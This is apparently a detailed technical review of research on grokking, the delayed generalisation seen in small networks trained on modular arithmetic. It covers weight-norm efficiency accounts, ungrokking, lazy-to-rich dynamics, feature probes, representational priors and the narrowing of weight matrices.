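According to Varma and colleagues, a network trained with weight decay switches from memorising to generalising because the generalising circuit is more efficient. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same output scores with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

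In their account, grokking requires the generalising circuit to be both more efficient than the memorising circuit and slower to learn. They checked this in their two-circuit simulation. Held-out loss never fell when they made the generalising circuit less efficient, and it fell from the start when they made both circuits equally fast to learn.

Efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit that fits 1,001 examples also fits any 1,000 of them, so the most efficient circuit for the larger set cannot be more efficient than the best one for the smaller set. It will usually be less efficient, because the new example needs its own adjustment to the weights. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for the new example, so its efficiency stays the same.

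Suppose that memorisation needs 0.1 units of squared norm per example to reach a margin of 1, and that the generalising circuit needs 100 units however many examples there are. The two need the same squared norm when 0.1 × D = 100, so the critical dataset size, D, is 1,000 examples. The generalising circuit needs less squared norm than memorisation only when the dataset is larger than this. Varma and colleagues argue only that the norm needed for memorisation rises with dataset size, so the straight-line increase is a simplification.

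The network can also use both circuits at once. In the simulation, multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^1.2. The mixture with the smallest total weight norm therefore gives each circuit a share of the margin proportional to 1/P³, where P is the norm the circuit needs for a margin of 1. With the norms above, the shares are as follows.

| Training examples | Squared norm to memorise | Squared norm to generalise | Generalising circuit's share of the margin |
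|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 100 | 11% |
| 500 | 50 | 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 74% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 100 | 89% |

If a circuit's output grew at least as fast as the square of its weights, the circuit with the smaller weight penalty for a given output would produce the whole margin. In either case, stronger weight decay multiplies both circuits' penalties by the same factor, so it can speed up the switch but should not change the critical dataset size.

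To measure the norm that memorising and generalising circuits need in real networks, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They obtained memorising circuits by giving the training examples random labels, and generalising circuits by training on large datasets. As predicted, memorising more examples required a larger norm for the same output scores, while the norm of the generalising circuits did not depend on the number of examples. The required norm varied considerably between runs for both kinds, and the most efficient memorising circuits needed a smaller norm than some of the generalising ones.

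They also followed one randomly chosen grokking run. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm peaked. By about step 1,500, the generalising circuit contributed more to the correct answer's score than the memorising circuit, but held-out loss only began to fall at about step 3,500. The true crossover may have come later, because their method counts some of the memorising circuit's output as the generalising circuit's.

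### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used the critical dataset size to predict a previously unreported effect, which they call ungrokking. If a network that has generalised is trained further on fewer examples than this size, memorisation becomes more efficient than generalisation, and the network should return to memorising.

They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. With the smallest subsets, held-out accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Held-out accuracy dropped sharply below a certain subset size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. They found the same pattern in most of their other modular-arithmetic and reordering tasks.

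This experiment is stronger evidence than observations of circuits during an ordinary run, because the experimenters changed one thing and correctly predicted the result. The generalising circuit still gave the correct output for every remaining training example, so training errors cannot explain why the network stopped using it. Other networks lose their ability to generalise late in training without any change to the data.

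Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues reasoned that a network might then use a mixture of both and generalise late but only partly, which they call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six did so, including one with a held-out accuracy of 83%. Other networks stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% after 8 million passes through the data and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. The team suspects that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit.

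Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because it was rare and the theory allowed for it but did not require it. The two experiments also gave different critical sizes. Networks that had already generalised fell to about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch reached that level with about 2,000. If the critical size depended only on the most efficient circuits available, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. They also do not explain why generalising circuits take longer to learn.

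### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the efficiency account is that some networks grok without weight decay, as in the division experiment by Power and colleagues. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured how often a network with 12,000 weights grokked addition modulo 10, using ten runs per setting. The network grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Weight decay therefore helped but was not necessary, and too much prevented learning. These values do not carry over to other set-ups. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best weight decay for a transformer was 5,000 times that for a simpler network trained with a different optimiser.

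Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent, which reduces the loss step by step, also favors efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does, and that the two effects add together. This would fit the observation in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) that the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay.

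*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of late generalisation that does not rely on the weight norm. A network can begin in a "lazy" regime, where it fits the training data using its initial features, and only later enter a "rich" regime, where it learns new ones. Generalisation comes late if the initial features suit the task poorly and there is enough data to learn better ones, but not so much that training and held-out loss fall together.

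*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that grokking can occur without weight decay in a simple model inspired by sparse parity. Each input contains a weak core feature that determines the label exactly, along with many pure-noise features. The model multiplies the core feature by two trainable weights and each noise feature by one. It learns to use the core feature slowly because the feature is weak and each of its two weights grows at a rate proportional to the other. Meanwhile, the weights on the noise features quickly fit chance patterns in the training labels.

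One of their experiments used 400 examples and 360 noise features. The noise features alone can remove about 90% of the squared error, which is enough to get nearly all training answers right. The remaining 10% of the error keeps increasing the core feature's contribution. Suppose that contribution starts at 1% of its final value and the core feature is a hundredth as strong as a typical noise feature. By their formula, held-out accuracy then reaches 95% at a training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) of about 3,100. If the core feature is instead a tenth as strong as a typical noise feature, the training time is about 310.

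In this model, with the weaker core feature, adding a weight decay of 0.0001 lengthens the delay to about 3,900 units, and a weight decay of 0.001 keeps accuracy below 95% permanently.

In this model, accuracy plateaus while the training loss keeps falling slowly towards zero. When the noise features outnumber the examples, they can remove the training error completely. No error then remains to increase the core feature's contribution, so the model does not generalise. The model is also given the core feature, whereas a network learning sparse parity has to discover it.

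In a real network, cross-entropy loss should never reach zero, because that would require an infinite margin. But computers round numbers, so the loss can become exactly zero in practice. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) cites work by Prieto and colleagues, who attribute the absence of grokking without weight decay or similar regularization to these rounding errors. This may be why Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in modular addition without such regularization.

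When weight decay is used, it appears to set how long grokking is delayed. Truong and colleagues derived a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and proportional to the logarithm of how much the squared weight norm has to shrink. Their 293 experimental runs supported this. A correlation between the norm and grokking does not show causation, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) described the causal link as unclear. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tested the link by holding the norm at chosen values during training. Keeping the norm high delayed grokking but did not prevent it. Varying the norm changed the time to grokking by a factor of about 19, compared with about 2 for the learning rate.

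Xu and colleagues proved that a linear model trained with ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, can fit its training data early, perform poorly on unseen data for a long time and eventually generalise. Their model has more weights than training examples, so the examples determine only some combinations of the weights. Gradient descent fits those combinations quickly. The others keep their random initial values, which don't affect predictions on the training examples but cause errors on new inputs, and only weight decay removes them.

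The standard experiment used a model with 1,000 weights, 100 training examples, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The model fits the training data within a few hundred steps. The leftover random weights produce a squared error of about 0.9 on new inputs, and each step shrinks that error by 0.02%, so reaching the threshold of 0.01 takes roughly 23,000 steps. It would take ten times as many steps with a tenth of the weight decay, and the model would never reach the threshold without any.

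No generalising circuit needs to form during this plateau. In that experiment, a model that always output zero would have an error of only 0.001 on new inputs, well below the threshold. The improvement comes entirely from removing random initial weights, so a long delay before generalisation is not enough to show that anything new was forming in the network.

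## Features that improve before the readout uses them

Held-out accuracy can rise because a network has formed better features, or because its readout, the final layer that turns features into answers, has started using features that already existed. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, so several experiments from 2026 measure the features separately during the plateau. One researcher also altered the features during training to see whether the delay would change.

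### Fitting a second readout during the plateau

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 31. Each of their 20 runs started from new random weights and a new random split of the 961 input pairs, with 768 for training and 193 held out. They computed the relative variation of the training loss (highest divided by lowest, minus one) using the loss at every step, so a brief spike would count.

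Their Fourier fraction measures how much of the hidden layer's activity depends only on the sum a + b, which determines the answer. Suppose that in addition modulo 3, a neuron's activity is 5, 3 and 4 on the three pairs that sum to 0, then 2, 0 and 1 on the pairs that sum to 1, and 1 on all three pairs that sum to 2. The overall average is 2, and the squared distances from it add up to 22. If each value is replaced with the average for its sum (4, 1 or 1), the squared distances add up to 18, so the Fourier fraction is 18/22, or about 0.82. For a whole layer, both totals include all the neurons. The fraction is 1 if every neuron responds only to the sum, and 0 if each neuron's average activity is the same for every sum.

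Features can have a high Fourier fraction without supporting correct answers, so the team fitted a second readout to the hidden activity at regular intervals, using only the training pairs and a penalty on squared weights. They never installed this readout in the network, so it had no effect on training. If it answers held-out pairs correctly while the network does not, the features are already good enough and the network's own readout causes the errors.

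The team chose the window, steps 4,500 to 12,000, before starting the 20 runs. Throughout this window, every run classified all its training pairs correctly, and the loss stayed near 1.5 with a relative variation of 6.3–7.8%. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the correct answer, so the networks classified the pairs correctly but with low confidence. Over the same steps, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, and held-out accuracy from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. The refitted readout reached 90% on held-out pairs by step 6,500 in every run. The networks themselves reached 90% between steps 9,631 and 11,665, at least 3,100 steps later.

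A network that adds correctly with a Fourier fraction of 0.12 scores about four times the 1/32 that activity pointing in a random direction would average. Even an ideal network can score well below 1. In networks whose neurons square their input, the solution with the widest margins has a fraction of only 0.4, because squaring the sum of two waves also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b.

The runs are good evidence that features can change and become useful while the loss is nearly flat, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The team had used earlier runs to search for a suitable set-up, with a selection rule that used held-out accuracy. They had also multiplied the initial first-layer weights by 24 and divided the initial readout weights by 24. Long before the window began, each run had fitted its training data, got a few pairs wrong again and recovered. Every training pair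 was correct inside the window.

The optimiser was also unusual because each step had a fixed length, however small the gradient was. In plain gradient descent, the steps get shorter as the gradient shrinks. Each update moved the hidden weights equally far along every direction in which the gradient was nonzero, and weight decay then shrank the weights as usual. With these updates, the weights can keep moving even when the loss is flat.

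### What the theorems assume

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved two theorems for networks with one hidden layer. Both assume the same fixed-length updates, no weight decay on the readout, and specially constructed starting weights. Neither shows that training from random weights would reach such a starting point.

In one theorem, the training set consists of the pairs (a, b) whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, for a prime p of at least 101. The loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss of uniform guessing, yet the network classifies every training pair correctly throughout. Held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100%, and the Fourier fraction rises by almost 0.10. The theorem requires a network with at least p(p² + 3)/2 neurons, which is 515,302 when p is 101.

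The proof uses three groups of neurons. The core group classifies the training pairs correctly by a small margin and barely changes. The second group is active only on held-out pairs, where it pushes the output toward wrong answers. As this group decays, the core's correct contribution dominates and held-out accuracy jumps. The third group does not affect any answer, and none of its activity depends on the sum alone, so its decay raises the Fourier fraction. The useful computation exists from the start, so the improvement in this construction resembles the cleanup phase in modular addition more than the formation of a circuit.

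The other theorem allows a random training set of about 80% of the pairs and a loss near any chosen positive level, provided p is large enough. The refitted readout is accurate from the first step onwards, while the network becomes accurate only at the end of the window. With p²(p − 1)² neurons, the initial features can already express every function of the two inputs. The refitted readout improves because it selects a better combination of the existing features, which gain no new information.

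The theorems establish that the loss can stay flat while generalisation is delayed and the Fourier fraction rises. Any evidence that networks build useful features from random weights must come from the experiments alone.

### Where deeper networks fall short

For networks with two to five hidden layers, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan selected a band around the peak of the loss without looking at held-out results. A run passed if at least 75% of the rise in held-out accuracy from 10% to 90% fell inside the band, the Fourier fraction of the last hidden layer rose by at least 0.02 inside the band, the network got all training pairs right at every check, and final held-out accuracy was at least 99%. Of the 40 runs at each depth, 40 passed with three layers, 39 with four and 38 with five. Only 34 passed with two layers, short of the 37 that the team had required in advance.

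These results depended on careful tuning. When the team changed the modulus to 23, doubled the width to 512 or replaced the special updates with ordinary gradients scaled to a fixed length, no run passed. The networks with scaled gradients still generalised, but their loss kept falling while they did, instead of staying flat. After retuning for addition modulo 47 and 61, 155 of 160 runs met a looser criterion, which used windows chosen after training and allowed the loss to rise, but only 9 met the original one.

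The loss of a one-block transformer trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 113 was not flat either, falling by 7–10% while held-out accuracy rose. The team then multiplied the output scores by a factor that decayed from 2 towards 1 during training, which slowly lowered the network's confidence. With this change, the loss increased by a median of 33% while the networks generalised, and all ten runs passed a similar test, even on held-out pairs whose reverse was also held out. The networks were therefore not simply copying the answer to 5 + 3 from 3 + 5. With two blocks, the networks later began to misclassify training pairs, and no run passed.

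In the one-block transformer, the order of events was also reversed. The ordinary refitted readout reached 50% accuracy on held-out pairs a median of 1,200 steps after the network did. This readout weighted all 56 possible frequencies equally, while the features carried only 7 to 13 of them. When the team restricted it to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, it reached 50% accuracy a median of 700 steps before the network did.

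But the network's own output scores, restricted to the same eight frequencies, led by about as much. The readout was therefore already using the general features, and memorised terms were obscuring the result, as Nanda and colleagues had found with their restricted loss. A readout can use good features and still give wrong answers because of other terms it adds, so "good features, bad readout" is too simple a description of this case.

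### The switch from fixed to changing features

The lazy-to-rich account of Kumar and colleagues (a different team from Kumar and Sankaranarayanan) ties the delay to the moment when features start to change. In the lazy regime, before that moment, a straight-line approximation describes the network's output well:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the initial weights, w is the current weights, and ∇f measures how much a small change in each weight changes the output. Because ∇f keeps its initial value, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. It can fit the training data this way if many weights each move a little.

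Multiplying a network's output by a large number makes the network lazier. If the multiplier is 100, each weight has to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output, so the features have hardly changed by the time the network fits its data. Kumar and colleagues varied this multiplier to control how lazy the network was, and divided the learning rate by the square of the multiplier so that early training would proceed at the same speed for every value.

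The main example is a task with random inputs, in which the answer is half the square of a weighted sum of them. The neurons respond mostly in proportion to their input, with only a small squared term, so the initial features suit the task badly. The network starts by fitting the training data with linear functions, and its held-out loss rises. Later its weights line up with the hidden weighted sum, and the held-out loss falls. With 100 inputs and a squared term of moderate strength, a network with fixed features would need on the order of 10,000 examples to generalise, while one that changes its features needs on the order of 100. With training sets between those sizes, the network can generalise only if it learns new features, so learning them late produces grokking.

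This network and a second one, trained on addition modulo 23, did not use weight decay, and the weight norm grew in both during training. The falling norm that Varma and colleagues emphasise is therefore not necessary. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights delay generalisation by making the network lazier. As evidence, they removed the delay by lowering only the output multiplier, both in a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues and in a network that classified handwritten digits. In the digit network, they left the initial weight norm unchanged.

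Later theory has built on this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* derives a fast phase that converges to the lazy solution and a slower phase that leads to the feature-learning one. A 2025 position paper, *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, attributes grokking to poor initialisation, arguing that a network that starts outside the lazy regime generalises without the delay.

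### Features improve before onset

If features stay fixed until held-out accuracy begins to rise, a measure of their quality should stay flat until then. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues tested this prediction in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They divided each network into a representation (everything up to the last hidden activity) and a readout. They tracked both in transformers and simpler networks without attention, on modular addition, the reordering of five objects and sparse parity.

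To measure the representation, they grouped the network's activity by correct answer, which gives a cloud of points for each answer. They then projected the clouds onto a few random directions and tested whether a linear boundary could still separate them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of random directions at which this succeeds at least half the time. A lower number means the clouds are easier to separate.

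The critical dimension is sensitive to a difference that an ordinary probe misses, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the points from two classes form clouds whose centres are four units apart along the horizontal axis, with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction. A classifier that uses the horizontal axis is about 98% accurate, whatever the clouds' vertical spread. If the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees, the best classifier on that line is still about 98% accurate when the vertical standard deviation is 0.1, but only 58% accurate when it is 10. The best readout in the full space is equally accurate in both cases, but a readout pointing in a slightly wrong direction fails only in the second.

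It fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and the network, 20–80% of its total fall on training inputs and 5–50% of its fall on held-out inputs came before grokking began. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves continuously, but more slowly than the readout adapts to the training data.

The team placed onset at the point where held-out accuracy passes 5% of its final maximum, or 60% accuracy for sparse parity. The 95% threshold common elsewhere would place onset much later, so at least as much of the improvement would come before it. These percentages include improvement from before the network had fitted its training data, so they do not show how much took place during the plateau. The figures for held-out inputs are more informative than those for training inputs, because memorising the training answers could make the training clouds easier to separate.

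For the readout, Chou and colleagues compared two tables of similarities between inputs, one based on hidden activity and the other on whether inputs share an answer. Under idealised conditions, the match between these tables determines how quickly a fresh readout would begin to learn. Before onset, the match was much better for training inputs than for held-out ones, and the gap shrank as the networks generalised. Networks that generalised without a delay had a much smaller gap. The team takes this as a sign that the readout's updates favour the training data. But the calculation uses only the hidden activity and the correct answers, so the gap equally reflects features that group training inputs better than new ones.

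These results count against a strict version of the lazy account, in which the features don't change until onset. They are compatible with a looser version, in which the features change all along but too slowly to help at first. Kumar and colleagues' experiments with the output multiplier fit the looser version as well as the strict one. Chou and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment when they removed the delay from most of their comparison networks. They shrank the initial readout weights, usually together with other changes such as more training data.

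### A delay in classifying handwritten digits

Grokking on images would suggest that the effect extends beyond arithmetic. The best-known case, by Liu and colleagues, uses MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Grokking appears when the network starts with unusually large weights and trains on only 1,000 of the images. Chou and colleagues reproduced it with initial weights six times the standard size. Their network ended at about 80% accuracy, while a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, can reach nearly 98%.

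This network's features got worse before onset. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the last hidden layer fell, and the critical dimension rose. The gap between training and held-out accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, so the network's readout had fitted the training images more closely than its features required. Chou and colleagues attribute the apparent grokking to a badly calibrated readout on top of deteriorating features, both caused by the training set-up.

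They support this by showing that the delay disappears with standard initial weights and 10,000 images. That comparison is weak evidence because it changes both the initial weights and the amount of data, and the delay in modular addition also disappears with enough data. The falling probe accuracy is stronger evidence, since the features in their arithmetic networks improved before onset. It does not contradict Kumar and colleagues, who removed the delay on MNIST with the output multiplier, because large initial weights could both make a network lazy and damage its features.

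### Changing the delay through weights and confidence

Measurements like these show which changes come first, but not what controls the delay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tests this more directly by holding the norm fixed, rescaling all weights after every step. In ordinary runs on addition modulo 59, the norm had fallen to about 54.6 when the networks generalised. Networks held at 85% of that value generalised after a median of 1,492 steps. The median rose to 4,077 steps at 100%, 13,426 at 115% and 27,925 at 130%. Over most of this range, the delay grew exponentially with the norm.

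Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back to its usual course. Changing the norm also had less effect in a transformer with layer normalisation, which resets the size of the internal activity and so prevents most weights from setting the size of the output.

That last finding suggests that the norm matters because it affects the output. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, tested this by holding the norm fixed and dividing the output scores by a constant before computing the loss. In addition modulo 59, raising the norm by 15% had lengthened the time to generalisation from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Dividing the scores back to their original size, with the norm still high, undid 83% of that increase, and it undid 89% of the increase for modulo 97. The time the networks took to fit their training data barely changed,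 so the division did not speed up training in general.

Truong argues that large scores make the network almost certain of its training answers, so cross-entropy produces gradients too small to drive much further learning. With squared error, where the targets fix the size of the scores, raising the norm had about half the effect, and the size of the scores did not explain that effect.

Dividing the scores by a constant is essentially what Kumar and colleagues did when they lowered their output multiplier. The effect of shrinking the output therefore has two explanations. A smaller output forces the weights to move further to fit the data, which changes the features more. It also keeps the network less confident, which leaves more error to learn from. Both explanations may be right, but neither experiment set the features directly.

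### Adding structure to the features

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, did set out to change the features themselves. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97, with weight decay and a limit of 50,000 passes through the training data. Howe added a second loss that divides the training pairs into groups and rewards the network for giving similar internal activity to pairs in the same group and different activity to the rest. For a pair i and another member q of its group, the added loss is

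−log [exp(zᵢ · z_q / 0.1) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / 0.1)]

averaged over the members of the group and summed over the training pairs. Each z is a list of 64 numbers computed from the last hidden activity and scaled to length 1, and the sum in the denominator runs over all other training pairs. The loss is low when the network's activity for i resembles its activity for q more than its activity for pairs outside the group.

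Only the grouping varied. The true grouping put pairs with the same a + b together, as the task requires. A related grouping put pairs with the same a − b together. This is wrong for addition, but a network can compute it from the same waves that the Fourier algorithm uses, combined with different signs. A random grouping had the same group sizes as the true one but no learnable pattern, so a network could satisfy it only by memorising. Howe counted a run as generalising once held-out accuracy stayed at 95% or more for three checks in a row.

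| Grouping in the added loss | Runs that generalised | Median time compared with the same run without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 | 0.80 to 1.22, depending on strength |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 | 1.06 to 1.33, depending on strength |
| Random | 0 of 20 | at least 2.2 |
| None, weight norm copied from the a + b runs | 0 of 15 | at least 2.2 |

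The last row covers a side effect of the added loss, which raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. That increase alone should greatly delay grokking. Howe therefore recorded the norm throughout each run with the true grouping and imposed it on an ordinary run with the same initial weights and training pairs. The ordinary runs became almost completely confident in their training answers and never generalised. The networks with the true grouping generalised despite their large norms, so the norm cannot explain their success.

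The comparison between the true and random groupings is even stronger evidence that features play a causal role. The added loss had the same form, strength and group sizes in both, and both kinds of run had large norms and only moderate confidence. Only the content of the groups differed by design, so it must have caused the difference in outcome. A network pushed towards features that suit the task can generalise, while one pushed towards unsuitable features is held back.

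Random groups could be a special case, because they force the network to memorise in its hidden layer as well. At the highest strength, they delayed the fitting of the training data to between 10,000 and 15,000 passes. To address this, Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, tested a grouping that a network can learn but that requires different features. Two pairs belonged together if their first numbers were in the same band of ten and their second numbers were too, so 23 + 61 went with 28 + 65. Only 1 of 15 runs generalised. Some of the others had reached substantial held-out accuracy by the end, so the wrong features probably delayed generalisation beyond the limit rather than preventing it.

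### Uneven speedups

The evidence is less clear on whether the right features shorten the delay. If the delay were only the time needed to form them, supplying them should speed up every run. With the true grouping, the fastest run generalised after 2,000 passes, against 5,500 for its ordinary counterpart. But the median run was faster only at the highest of three strengths, and 8 of 30 runs did not generalise in time, although all ten ordinary runs did. Howe describes this as a race between two effects of the added loss, which builds useful features but also inflates the weights.

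To test that explanation, Howe held the norm at 45 while keeping the true grouping at its highest strength. All ten runs generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. However, the follow-up experiments showed that ordinary training is just as fast with the norm held near 45, and Howe corrected the earlier emphasis. The true grouping makes training more tolerant of a badly chosen norm. Above the best value, each increase of 10 in the norm slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, but training with the true grouping by a factor of only 1.22. These estimates come from three runs at each value.

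Other results in the follow-up are better evidence that features affect timing. One grouping joined only reversed pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so it used no answers. All 15 runs generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the ordinary speed. Learning that order does not matter cannot alone explain this, because only about 30% of held-out pairs have their reverse in the training set, and the runs had to reach 95% accuracy. However, reversed pairs do share a sum, so this grouping is a small sample of the true one. It also inflated the weights less, which may partly explain its reliability.

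Howe also applied the true grouping for only part of training. All ten runs generalised at 2.7 times the ordinary speed when it was active for the first 2,000 passes, and all ten at 2.1 times the ordinary speed when it was active only from pass 2,000 to pass 4,000. The later window is the closest test here of whether changing features during the plateau affects when a network generalises. It fell within the plateau because ordinary networks fit their training data within a few hundred passes and none generalised before pass 5,500. Changing the features at that stage brought generalisation forward, even though the added loss had stopped long before the typical run generalised.

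The effect also differs from that of simply strengthening the training signal. Grokfast, an existing method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, sped up all five of Howe's runs that used it compared with their ordinary counterparts, with a median speedup of about 1.3. When Howe combined it with the true grouping at its standard strength, none of the ten runs generalised within the limit. At a tenth of that strength, five of ten did.

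Nearly all of this evidence comes from one task with one modulus and one share of training data. Howe repeated the main comparison on multiplication modulo 97, where all five ordinary runs and none of the five runs with random groups generalised. This is a modest extension, because multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime has the same structure as adding modulo one less than that prime. On artificial grammar tasks, in which the network had to match verbs to subjects, it generalised without memorising first, so there was no delay to shorten. Choosing a helpful grouping also required knowing which features the finished network would use, which researchers usually do not know in advance for images or ordinary text.

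## Weight matrices narrow to a few directions as the network generalises

A network that adds using a handful of waves needs only a small part of each weight matrix, and weight matrices tend to become simpler around the time a network generalises. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that the network first memorises its training data, and that weight decay then makes it generalise by pushing its matrices towards a simpler form. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tested in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* whether the simplification comes early enough to be the cause, and whether imposing it from the start speeds up generalisation.

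### Singular directions and effective rank

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Any matrix can be broken down into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output, and each pair has a number called its singular value. The matrix takes the part of the input that lies along each input direction, multiplies it by the singular value, and outputs the result along the matching output direction.

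The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) and the matrix with rows (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1) both multiply an input along (1, 1) by 4. Along (1, −1), the first multiplies by 2 and the second by only 0.2. Deleting the weaker direction turns either matrix into one with a 2 in every position. That changes each entry of the first matrix by 1, but each entry of the second by only 0.1, so the second is nearly a one-direction matrix.

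The effective rank expresses this as a number. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The first matrix has shares of 0.67 and 0.33, which give an effective rank of 1.89. The second has shares of 0.95 and 0.05, which give 1.21. A matrix with k equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of k. Doubling every weight leaves the shares unchanged, so the effective rank measures how widely a matrix's strength is spread across directions, regardless of the matrix's overall size.

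### When the matrices narrow

Mehendale and Chopra trained one-layer transformers like those of Nanda and colleagues on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. Of 30 runs at the standard weight decay, 29 generalised within 25,000 steps. The remaining run and six more runs with weaker weight decay memorised the training pairs without generalising, giving the team seven networks for comparison.

Earlier studies mostly observed the effective rank falling after a network had both memorised its training data and begun to generalise, so they could not show which event the fall followed. In this study the two events were far apart. All 29 networks had fitted their training data by step 250, while onset (95% held-out accuracy) came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the hidden neurons fell most steeply about 900 steps after onset, whether onset was early or late, and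 the correlation between the two times was 0.99. The team trained half of the networks only after deciding how to measure the timing, and the lag in these new runs was nearly the same.

These figures exclude the first 4,000 steps, when the random starting weights decay to 2% of their initial size. This decay alone cuts the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value, even in networks that never generalise. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank fell by a further 60% in the networks that generalised and by 15–23% in the seven that did not.

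The fall started before its steepest point, on average 1,900 steps before onset, when held-out accuracy was about 34%. More than a third of the fall was over by onset. But in 28 of the 29 runs it started only after held-out accuracy had reached 10%. The narrowing therefore happens during the plateau after fitting, but accuracy is already rising when it starts, so it is not hidden progress of the kind that showed up in the restricted loss.

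A second network generalised without first narrowing. It had one hidden layer of 128 neurons that square their input, and it was trained to minimise the squared error between its outputs and a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. All 15 runs generalised at around step 12,600. The effective rank of the first layer was then about 116, slightly above its starting value of 114.6. It began to fall noticeably about 6,400 steps later and ended at 104.

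Even that late fall depended on the optimiser. Near the end of training, the gradients are so small that a constant in the AdamW formula, meant to prevent division by zero, controls the size of the steps. When the team made this constant a hundred times larger from step 20,000, the effective rank rose to 117.8 and held-out accuracy stayed at 100%. The effect of removing weight decay also counted against the proposed explanation in this network. The onset did not change, and the later fall in effective rank was larger.

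### Counting directions by accuracy and by output

Effective rank describes all the weights, including some that may not affect the network's output. Researchers usually measure how many directions a network needs by keeping only the strongest few directions of a matrix and checking whether the network maintains its held-out accuracy. By this measure, the squared-error network seemed to narrow, needing about 110 of its 128 directions at step 12,500 and only 65 at step 20,000.

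Over the same period, the median margin grew from 0.105 to 0.470. If deleting a direction cut the correct answer's lead by 0.2, the typical answer would become wrong at step 12,500 but stay right at step 20,000, even though the direction contributes the same amount to the output at both steps. A count of directions based on accuracy can therefore fall simply because margins have grown.

Mehendale and Chopra therefore also counted the fewest directions that keep the outputs themselves within 10% of their original values, measured over all held-out pairs together. An untrained network needed 116 directions. The squared-error network needed 122 before onset, 122 at step 20,000 and 127 at the end, so the apparent narrowing came entirely from the growing margin.

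In the transformer, the output count did fall. Each of the four matrices they examined needed between 27 and 53 directions three thousand steps before onset, and 8 to 13 at the end of training. They call this narrowing subspace crystallisation. The averages below are for the matrix that feeds the neurons, along with the two losses that Nanda and colleagues introduced, both computed here on the training pairs.

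| Steps from onset | Held-out accuracy | Directions needed | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | 16% | 28.0 | 2.09 | 4.8 |
| −500 | 82% | 18.3 | 0.26 | 16.6 |
| 0 | 97% | 15.9 | 0.12 | 16.2 |
| +3,000 | 100% | 13.8 | 0.12 | 18.4 |

The restricted loss had completed half its fall about 2,000 steps before onset. For three of the four matrices, the output count reached its halfway point about 1,000 steps later, at about the same time as the excluded loss, while the embedding narrowed later still, around onset. So most of the general circuit forms first, and the matrices narrow as the memorising parts disappear. The final count also fits the known algorithm, since the embedding used about four frequencies with two directions each, or about eight directions in total.

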